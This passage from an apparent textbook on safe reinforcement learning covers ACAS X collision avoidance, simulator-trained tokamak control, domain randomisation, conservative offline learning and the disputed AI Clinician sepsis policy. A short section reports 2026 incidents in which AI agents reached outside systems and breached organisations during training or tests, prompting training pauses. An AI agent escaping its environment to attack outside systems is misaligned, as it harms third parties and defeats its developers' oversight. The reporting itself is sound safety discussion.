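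These figures all come from the developers, and savings are hard to measure because the demand for cooling changes with the weather and the load. Still, they show that a learned controller can run real equipment profitably while operators can still override it. The conditions were favourable, with minutes between decisions, years of records and a fallback that works from almost any state. A car travelling at 20 m/s has no such fallback once an obstacle is closer than the car's true stopping distance.

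## Planning in models and learning in simulators

When a system has no reliable fallback, the designer can let the controller make its mistakes in a model instead. For mid-air collision avoidance, there is hardly any other choice. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet transport at about one collision in 650 million flight hours. At 75 million flight hours a year, that is about one every nine years, so real collisions are too rare for a controller to learn from, even if that were allowed.

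A planner can compute a policy from a model before the first flight, and a reinforcement learner can practise in a simulator. Either way, nobody gets hurt during training, but the safety of the final policy depends on how closely the model or simulator matches the real system.

### Collision avoidance as a Markov decision process

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its hand-written rules project both aircraft forward in straight lines and, if the paths come too close, pick the direction that gives the most separation. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller who contradicted the system. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) states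 that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the other crew, but its rules did not allow this.

Such rules are hard to change. A version of TCAS with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*).

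The successor, ACAS X, uses a policy computed from an MDP. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early prototype with five state variables.

| State variable | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,000 to 1,000 ft | 21 |
| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min | 21 |
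| Intruder's vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft are horizontally closest | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Current advisory and time until the pilot responds | | 23 |

Multiplying the last column gives 8.7 million states. The system can either withhold an advisory or tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It can later reverse the advisory or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. In the model, the pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond to the first advisory and three seconds to respond to a change. Aircraft not following an advisory accelerate up or down at random.

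Real altitudes fall between the grid's values, so the planner divides the probability of each outcome among the nearest grid points. If an outcome puts the intruder 130 feet above, for example, 70 per cent of its probability goes to 100 feet and 30 per cent to 200 feet.

The planner minimises expected cost. A near-collision, with less than 100 feet of vertical separation at the closest point, adds 1 to the cost. A first alert and a reversal each add 0.01, a strengthening adds 0.009, and each second without an advisory subtracts 0.0001.

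The planner uses value iteration, with costs in place of rewards, and works backwards from the moment of closest approach, one second at a time. An encounter in this model lasts at most 40 seconds, so the planner needs no discount factor and does not risk stopping too early. It took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table with the expected cost of each available action in each state. In flight, the system estimates the state once per second, looks up the costs and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, without any learning or planning.

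Because sensors are noisy, the system averages each action's cost over the possible states, weighted by their probability. Suppose the intruder has a 90 per cent chance of passing clear and a 10 per cent chance of being on a collision course. If it passes clear, the cost is 0 for silence and 0.01 for a descent. If it is on a collision course, the cost is 0.30 for silence and 0.03 for a descent. The average is 0.03 for silence and 0.012 for a descent, so the system issues an advisory. If it used only the most likely state, it would stay silent.

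### What the costs and the model lead to

With an alert penalty of 0.01, the system should alert when doing so lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than about one percentage point. A developer of ACAS X told the Flight Safety Foundation that a perfectly safe system could alert pilots all the time. Pilots would soon stop trusting it, and unnecessary manoeuvres could bring them close to other aircraft.

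In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for advising a descent, 0.013 for issuing no advisory and 0.020 for advising a climb. The system advised a descent and strengthened the advisory eight seconds later, when the intruder levelled off. The aircraft passed with 396 feet of vertical separation. In the same encounter, TCAS first advised a climb and then reversed it, and the vertical separation was 94 feet.

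The computed policy also delays its alert when the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude. Waiting a few seconds shows which one will end up higher and avoids committing the pilot to the wrong direction. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

The policy also never issues a first alert with five seconds or less to go, because the modelled pilot can't respond in time. This assumption is unrealistic. A real pilot might react in three seconds, so a late alert could still help. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, point out that safety can suffer when pilots deviate from a fixed response model. The later ACAS X model assigns some probability to a wide range of response delays.

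Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared the prototype with TCAS on a million simulated head-on encounters designed to be difficult.

| | Prototype | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions | 3 | 169 |
| Alerts | 690,406 | 994,317 |
| Strengthened advisories | 92,946 | 40,470 |
| Reversals | 9,569 | 197,315 |

This comparison favours the prototype, because the encounters followed the same model the planner had used. Further tests therefore used encounter models that differed from the planner's. In one series, the planner assumed random accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 ft/s², while the encounters used values from 0 to 15 ft/s². Performance declined as the two values diverged, but the prototype still did better than TCAS overall.

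A harder test used a million encounters from a model based on nine months of radar recordings. With an alert cost of 0.01, the prototype had fewer near-collisions than TCAS and gave about as many alerts. At 0.1, it still had fewer near-collisions and gave far fewer alerts. This is better evidence of robustness, although the encounters were still simulated.

### Tuning the costs against recorded encounters

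Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose the prototype's costs somewhat arbitrarily. Holland and colleagues then spent fifteen months adjusting the costs for ACAS X. In each of nine rounds, they changed the costs, recomputed the table and ran it on millions of modelled encounters. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts, and measured collision risk, disruption to air traffic and how acceptable the advisories would be to pilots.

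The first version was safer than TCAS but had nearly five times as many reversals. In one encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Holland and colleagues raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which bans it. To make alerts less disruptive, they also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised one.

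The standard safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The risk ratio was 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for the final version of ACAS X, a reduction of 59 per cent. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen without any system, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. TCAS itself would cause about 16 of the 36, and ACAS X about 8 of the 15.

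Holland and colleagues report a 59 per cent reduction in alerts in their summary but 50 per cent in the text, and they also give two figures for the reduction in reversals, 65 and 68 per cent. Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude fell by 53 per cent. Strengthened advisories rose by 6 per cent, because ACAS X tends to start with a gentler instruction.

This was trial-and-error cost design, which Knox and colleagues criticised in research on driving. It was less risky here because the planner finds the best policy for the discretised model. The engineers could therefore rule out incomplete training and trace bad behaviour to the costs or the model. They also had written goals and realistic test data. However, the alert rates come from the same recorded encounters that guided the tuning, so they may be too optimistic for new traffic.

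An earlier version gave 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that their model left out these approaches, in which aircraft deliberately fly close together. The developers later built a separate variant, ACAS Xo, for such procedures.

### Replacing the table with neural networks

A lookup table grows quickly with the number of state variables. Corteguera (2020) notes that dynamic programming requires collision-avoidance systems to divide continuous variables into steps and to treat horizontal and vertical movement separately. ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, also advises turns, and an early table for it took up more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers reduced the storage to less than 3 megabytes by training 45 small neural networks to approximate the table.

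An approximation may be accurate at every tested input and still give dangerous advice for inputs in between. In 2017, a Stanford team and its collaborators introduced Reluplex, a program that can check a network over a whole range of inputs. The engineer states a property, such as "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn", and Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every input in the range.

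Each network has 300 units that output the larger of zero and their input. Once the case for each unit is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but there are $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, about $10^{90}$. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear problems so that it can leave most units undecided and split a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

It proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found a counterexample to another. That property required the network to either repeat the previous advisory or output "clear of conflict" when the drones had a large vertical separation and the previous advisory was to turn slightly left. For at least one input, the network did neither.

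Such a proof covers only the stated property of the network. It doesn't show that the original table is safe or that the sensors work. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou study the earlier step by applying probabilistic verification to ACAS X itself.

### The present status of ACAS X

The airliner version, ACAS Xa, now has regulatory approval, but it is less clear how widely airlines use it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, American and European standards bodies completed its technical standard in 2018, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted it in 2022, and Europe approved it for operation in March 2025. The federation says ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft.

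According to undated slides from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the agency stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II equipment in March 2022 but had not yet certified any ACAS Xa equipment. AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* describes ACAS X as optional and expected to enter use over the next few years. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the mandated system.

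A 2026 bill would require the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could give alerts at lower altitudes than it does now, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section*.

### Learning to control a plasma

ACAS X could use a table because five numbers were enough to describe an encounter. A controller receives far more measurements from a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. In 2022, a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a policy trained entirely in a simulator had controlled the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The policy reads about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second.

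The reward combines several objectives, including the plasma's current, position and shape. The software scores each from 0 to 1 based on the difference between its actual and target values, then takes a weighted average that gives the worst scores the most influence. For example, the geometric mean of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.43. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 increases the mean to 0.55, while raising one 0.9 to 1.0 increases it only to 0.45. The learner therefore gains little from perfecting the shape while the current is far off target.

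Exceeding the machine's operating limits ends the run with a large negative reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 10,000 steps per second, the learner's effective horizon is 10 milliseconds, and a penalty 50 milliseconds ahead keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight. This short horizon suits magnetic control because instabilities develop quickly. In the most elongated plasma the team tested, a small vertical displacement would grow by a factor of 2.7 in about 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control steps.

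The simulator calculates how the coils, the vessel and the plasma affect each other magnetically. It doesn't model how heat moves through the plasma, and would be slower if it did. The team ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. A large network with memory estimated future reward during training, while a smaller one learned the policy. Only the smaller network ran on the machine, because the controller had to produce each action within 50 microseconds.

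The policy stayed frozen on the real tokamak, with exploration switched off. A conventional controller created the plasma before handing control to the policy. In its basic test, the team aimed to keep errors within 5 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 2 centimetres for the plasma's shape.

| Experiment | Typical error in current (kA) | Typical error in shape (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes | 0.62 | 0.75 |
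| Tall, highly unstable plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape planned for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reversed D shape ("negative triangularity") | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Exhaust spread over several points ("snowflake") | 0.50 | 0.65 |

In another experiment, the policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. These demonstrations show that a learned policy can transfer to a difficult physical system without further training. The team reported only a few runs of each kind, however, so it is hard to estimate how often a policy would fail. The team acknowledged that its policies aren't guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses, and recommended a fallback controller or interlock for machines that can't tolerate them.

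The designers still learned some things by trial and error on the machine. One early policy produced the right plasma using an unusual combination of coil currents that put mechanical forces on the structure. The reward did not account for these forces, so the team added a term for them in later experiments. It also added a reward for keeping coil currents away from zero, where the real power supplies could get stuck.

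### Trading pressure against stability

Higher plasma pressure produces more fusion power but makes tearing instabilities more likely. These break up the magnetic field that confines the plasma and can cause a disruption. In 2024, a team working on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, published a controller that adjusts the heating and shape of the plasma to prevent tearing. The controller learned in a neural-network model, trained on past experiments, that predicts the pressure and the chance of tearing a short time ahead.

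The reward increases with pressure while the predicted chance of tearing is below a threshold, and becomes negative above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A plasma with a pressure score of 2.4 and a tearing chance of 0.45 earns 2.4, while one with a score of 2.6 and a chance of 0.55 earns a negative reward. This works much like a safety constraint at each step. In experiments, the controller kept the predicted chance below the threshold while maintaining high performance in conditions that are difficult for preprogrammed control.

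Like a cost budget, the threshold gives the learner no reason to keep a safety margin, and small prediction errors matter most close to the threshold. The designer can lower the threshold to allow for these errors, but this sacrifices some pressure.

In 2025, researchers from the company Next Step Fusion reported using a simulator-trained magnetic controller on DIII-D as well. The controller works directly from magnetic measurements, without first reconstructing the plasma's shape.

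### How a policy exploits simulator errors

The simulation gap is the difference between how the simulator and the real system behave. Its errors tend to harm the learner more often than they help, because training selects for high simulated reward and so favors policies whose results the simulator overstates. This is the same process as reward hacking, except that the error is in the transitions instead of the reward.

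Suppose a robot can choose among ten routes that each have a true value of 6, and the simulator's estimate for each route has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The route with the highest estimate will then appear to be worth 7.5 on average. With a thousand routes, it will appear to be worth 9.2, although the robot still earns 6. Searching more routes therefore increases the overestimate for the chosen route, even though the simulator's estimates are right on average.

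Errors can also be systematic. Suppose a simulator checks for collisions ten times a second and treats the car as a point. At 2 m/s, the car moves 0.2 metres between checks, so the simulator always registers a collision with a post 0.2 metres thick. At 20 m/s, the car moves 2 metres between checks and passes through the post undetected nine times in ten. A learner would find that hitting posts is safer at high speed. An engineer who tested only slow driving would not notice the error.

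Small errors can also add up over time. Suppose the simulator gives the wrong next state with a probability of at most 0.001 per step, and the cost is between 0 and 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, one wrong state can change the total future cost by at most 100. There are effectively 100 steps at which this could happen, so the simulator can misjudge the total by up to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.01^2} = 9.9.$$

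If the cost budget is 5, a policy that appears to have zero cost could exceed it. This is a worst case, and a stable controller may correct most errors before they build up. But a designer who knows only the average error per step can't rule out the worst case.

The tokamak team knew its simulator was unreliable for some plasma conditions. It used rewards and ended training episodes early to keep the learner away from those conditions, so the policy had nothing to gain by exploiting the simulator's errors there. This works only for errors the engineers already know about.

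### Randomised simulators

Domain randomisation trains the learner in many versions of the simulator. At the start of each run, the software draws values for uncertain quantities, such as friction, mass or sensor delay, from chosen ranges. The learner usually doesn't receive these values, so it has to find a policy that works well across the ranges.

In the tokamak work, the software varied the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current distribution over ranges taken from earlier experiments. It also included delays, measurement noise and voltage offsets. The policy still worked under extra heating, even though the simulator had no model of heat transport, partly because the heating changed quantities that had already varied during training.

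A policy with memory could also infer current conditions from its past observations. The tokamak team considered this as a way to remove small persistent errors, but warned that such policies might become too specialised to the simulator.

Domain randomisation usually optimises the average over the simulators, so a policy can meet a safety constraint on average but violate it in some of them. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers don't know the fast route's crash probability and draw it uniformly between 0 and 0.04. The average is 0.02, so with a crash budget of 0.005 per trip, the robot takes the fast route on 25 per cent of trips. If the real probability is 0.04, it crashes on 1 per cent of trips, twice the budget.

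### Adding a cost for disagreement

SPiDR, an algorithm published in 2025, makes domain randomisation more pessimistic about safety. Its name is short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization". At each step, it compares the next states that differently randomised simulators predict for the same action, and adds their disagreement to the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,D(s,a).$$

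Here $D$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ converts it into cost. SOOPER treats its learned model's uncertainty the same way. The learner then solves an ordinary constrained MDP with the higher cost, so designers can keep their existing training software. If $\lambda$ is large enough and the randomised simulators represent the real system's possible behaviour, a policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it in reality.

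For the delivery robot, we can measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the crash probability, which is 0.0115. The table shows how $\lambda$ affects the robot.

| $\lambda$ | Crash probability assumed | Share of fast trips | Reward per trip if the true probability is 0.02 | Crashes per 1,000 trips if it is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 25% | 6.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 16% | 6.60 | 6.3 |
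| 1.73 | 0.040 | 12.5% | 6.48 | 5 |

With $\lambda = 1.73$, the robot meets its budget of five crashes per 1,000 trips even at the worst crash probability in the range. If the true probability is 0.02, this caution lowers the robot's reward by 0.47 per trip. A small $\lambda$ lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee that the robot meets the budget.

SPiDR reports that its method met the safety constraints despite the gap between simulation and reality, and still performed well. The tests covered simulated tasks and two real robots, a small race car and a four-legged robot.

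Disagreement among simulators can only reveal uncertainty that the engineers included. Wider parameter ranges cover more possibilities but make the policy more cautious, and no range of friction values will represent a pedestrian who is missing from every simulator. Engineers can use measurements from the real machine to choose the ranges. They can also continue training on real hardware, but then they again need a method of safe exploration.

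### Software agents in supposedly closed environments

A training environment for software can also have a way out that its designers missed. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had likely attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and Anthropic reported that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent reached an outside system during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

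## Learning from records instead of trials

Some systems have neither a good simulator nor a safe way to experiment. Doctors can't try random drug doses on critically ill patients, for example, but hospitals hold records of many thousands of treatments and their outcomes. Offline reinforcement learning computes a policy from such records without new experiments. Each record gives a state, the action someone took, the reward and the next state. Training harms nobody, but the learner can't test its estimates by trying an action.

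### Why rare actions look too good

Suppose a dispatcher chose the delivery robot's route on 1,000 trips. Besides the slow and fast routes, the dispatcher sometimes chose a shortcut. On the shortcut, the robot has a 50% chance of earning 10 and a 50% chance of crashing and earning nothing.

| Route | Recorded trips | Average recorded reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 697 | 6 | 6 |
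| Fast | 300 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 10 | 5 |

All three shortcut trips happened to succeed, which had a one-in-eight chance. Ordinary Q-learning on these records ranks the shortcut first, and the robot would then crash on half its trips. A robot that learned on the road would correct the estimate after a few crashes. With ten such routes, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one has a perfect record, so having more rarely tried actions makes the learner more likely to choose a bad one.

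In tasks with several steps, the error spreads. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimate among all actions in the next state, including actions that nobody ever took there. A neural network still produces estimates for those actions, and taking the maximum tends to select the most overestimated one. If this inflates each update by 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.99, the estimates end up 10 too high. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training uses estimates for actions missing from the records, but never for missing states. The finished policy may still reach unfamiliar states in use.

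### Conservative Q-learning

Most earlier methods kept the learned policy close to the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the value estimates of actions that the new policy favours and the records rarely contain. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, it repeatedly minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\,a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big],$$

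where $D$ is the set of records and $y$ is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under $\pi$. The first term pushes down the estimates for the policy's own actions, the second pushes up those for recorded actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

For the delivery robot, no trip affects the next, so the estimated value of a policy that always takes the same route is that route's average recorded reward minus $\alpha(1/b - 1)$, where $b$ is the route's share of the records. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the shortcut's value falls from 10 to 3.4, while the fast route's value is 9.75 and the slow route's is 5.99. With $\alpha = 0.0005$, the shortcut would still rank first. The designer has to choose $\alpha$ without road trials to check which setting is right.

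Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value if $\alpha$ is large enough to cover the sampling error. The required $\alpha$ shrinks with more records. The estimate for a single common action can still be too high. In their experiments, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, especially when the records mixed several kinds of behaviour.

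CQL penalises a rare action equally whether it is dangerous or excellent, so it can miss real improvements. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce this excess pessimism by learning from longer stretches of each recorded run instead of single steps. This moves the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the records. They report consistently better results than single-step methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks. A policy learned offline can also be the cautious starting point for further learning on the real system, as in one of the SOOPER experiments.

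### Falling back on the old policy

A hospital or a dispatcher already has a way of working, and may want a guarantee that the new policy is no worse. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give one for an algorithm called SPIBB:

1. It counts how often each action occurs in each state and marks those with fewer than $N$ records.
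2. For a marked action, the new policy copies the old policy's probability.
3. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among the unmarked ones.

With $N = 10$, the delivery robot still takes the shortcut on 0.3 per cent of trips, as the dispatcher did, and the fast route on all others.

Let $J$ be the true return of a policy and $\hat J$ its return in the model estimated from the records. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy $\pi$ and the old policy $\pi_b$ satisfy

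$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) + \big[\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big] - \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}.$$

The theorem assumes a finite MDP with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, where the absolute value of every return is at most $V_{\max}$. The designer must know the old policy's action probabilities, and the environment must behave the same way after deployment as it did when the records were collected.

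For the delivery robot, the estimated gain is 2.65 per trip. If each trip counts as a separate one-step problem, the bound rules out a loss with 95 per cent confidence only once $N$ reaches about 2,500. For a model with 750 states, 25 actions, returns between −100 and 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the last term to 10 would take about 17 billion records of every unmarked action in every state. In practice, researchers use far lower thresholds. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10 because it seemed to give the best compromise in tests.

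Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on small simulated problems, with 100,000 randomly generated sets of records for each. It did better than competing methods on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. A variant may also drop a marked action if its estimated value is low. This variant has no guarantee, but it was even safer in these tests.

"Safe" here means only that the return doesn't fall. The dispatcher's robot crashed on about 0.75 per cent of trips, and the SPIBB robot crashes on 2.1 per cent, because it loses only that delivery's reward when it crashes.

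### Estimating a new policy's value from old decisions

Before anyone uses a policy learned from records, its designers want to know how well it would perform. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from decisions made under the old policy. Its main tool is importance weighting, which gives a record more weight the more likely the new policy was to produce it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, describe the basic version. For $n$ patients, where patient $i$ has return $G_i$, the weight and the estimated value are

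$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i.$$

The products run over all of the patient's treatment steps. With enough records the estimate is right on average, but "enough" can be an enormous number. Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular treatment, and clinicians chose that treatment half the time at each of 20 steps. The share of records that follow the new policy throughout is

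$$0.5^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one in a million. That record has a weight of about a million, and all the others have a weight of zero. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, a hospital with a million records would on average base its estimate on one patient. There is a 37 per cent chance that no record matches, which gives an estimate of zero. With 4,000 records, the chance of finding even one match is about 0.4 per cent.

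Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. The estimate then always lies within the range of the observed outcomes, but it is biased. If only one record matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem on records of sepsis treatment. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, only 25 on average were treated as the learned policy recommended throughout. These patients also had shorter records, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. Estimates from a learned model of the patients were steadier but far too high. They put the learned policy's value at about 70, although a value of 50 would already mean that nobody died.

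### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, vasopressors, which are drugs that constrict the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that how to balance the two is still in dispute, and that over 40 per cent of patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, die in hospital.

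In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, applied offline reinforcement learning to this decision.

| Part of the problem | AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| States | 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 variables in each four-hour period |
| Actions | 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses, including none |
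| Reward | 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days, −100 if not |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Records for development | 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston hospital |
| Records for the final test | 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units, with survival in hospital as the outcome |

Komorowski and colleagues counted the transitions between states, left out those seen fewer than five times, and solved the resulting MDP by policy iteration. They built 500 such models with different groupings of patients and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit on a validation set.

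On the final test records, weighted importance sampling gave the AI policy a median value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. If discounting is ignored, these values correspond to death rates of about 8 and 22 per cent. The policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, and would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of the actual 17 per cent. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

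### Sicker patients and missing records

Treatment records can mislead a learner through confounding, because sicker patients get more treatment and also die more often. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and a drug lowers their risk of death from 50 to 40 per cent. For the other half, it lowers the risk from 10 to 8 per cent. If doctors give the drug to 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones, 34 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 18 per cent of untreated ones. A learner without data on severity would estimate that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death, although it lowers the risk in both groups.

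Including severity in the state solves the problem in this example, but with real patients, no statistical test can show that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. Recorded information can also be lost when software groups patients into states. Gottesman and colleagues learned a policy from 100 groups of patients, then repeated the grouping from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices.

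They also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the records contained hardly any who went untreated, the algorithm made the same shortcut error seen with robots, rating the untried option above treatments with known bad outcomes.

The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses for their own learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating anyone. All three showed the lowest mortality where the gap was smallest. Much of this pattern arises because patients who get small doses are less ill to begin with. Three of Gottesman's co-authors were also developers of the AI Clinician.

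### Jeter's critique and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original publication's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment. They argued that importance weighting skews the comparison, because the clinicians' score includes patients who died despite good care, while the AI policy's score can leave those patients out when the policy recommends a different treatment.

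They also objected to the four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within one period. The record may then show a vasopressor alongside normal average pressure, and the learner could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. In their own reconstruction, they showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the policy advised no treatment.

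Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to direct treatment. They objected that the reconstruction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and that a single patient proves little. These objections are good reasons not to judge the AI Clinician by the reconstruction. They defended the 90-day reward by arguing that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival, and they accepted that four-hour time steps are coarse.

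Their answer about the no-drug policy is less reassuring. They explained that the weighting keeps only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. The AI policy recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave, so its score can't come from the same selection. But their explanation implies that the method can rank a plainly bad policy above the doctors, so a high score is not enough to show that a policy is good. The AI Clinician's evaluation let the policy deviate from its recommendation 1 per cent of the time, so that no record had a weight of exactly zero. But that 1 per cent is split among 24 other actions, so a record with several mismatches still has a weight close to zero.

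The reply also gave two checks of the model. Mortality among patients simulated under the clinicians' policy was 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data. This shows that the model reproduces mortality under the treatment it was built from, but not that it predicts the effects of different treatment. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the recorded decisions matched the recommended one, while in the other 237, almost a third, 5 per cent or fewer did.

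Festor and colleagues (2022) later retrained the AI Clinician with safety requirements added to its reward, penalizing decisions that clinicians consider hazardous. The penalties can discourage decisions known to be dangerous even where the records contain little data. They don't remove confounding, and they cover only the hazards that someone listed.

### When to start vasopressin

OVISS, a study published in JAMA in 2025, used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned strategy favoured starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians had started it at 0.37, and current guidelines suggest roughly 0.25 to 0.50.

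This is a modest change to one decision, so it is easier to evaluate than a policy for every dose of two treatments. But *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, urges caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than expected from earlier trials. Across randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, patients who received them had 0.95 times the risk of death of those who didn't, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

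The trials give some support for starting vasopressin early. In VASST, which randomised 778 patients, vasopressin did not reduce deaths overall. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that among patients with less severe shock, 35.8 per cent of those on vasopressin died within 90 days, compared with 46.1 per cent of those on norepinephrine alone. This subgroup result needs confirmation. VANISH, a second trial, started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, even lower than OVISS recommends, and also found no overall reduction in deaths. However, it compared vasopressin with norepinephrine as the initial treatment, not early vasopressin with late.

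The randomised trial VASSPR directly tests when to start vasopressin. Its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes hospitals that alternate between starting the drug at a total vasopressor dose equivalent to 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Doctors may depart from the assigned threshold for individual patients. The investigators chose the thresholds from the range of current practice, not from a learned policy. A better result at 0.1 would support earlier treatment, but it wouldn't show that a rule adapted to each patient beats a fixed threshold.

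### What randomisation adds

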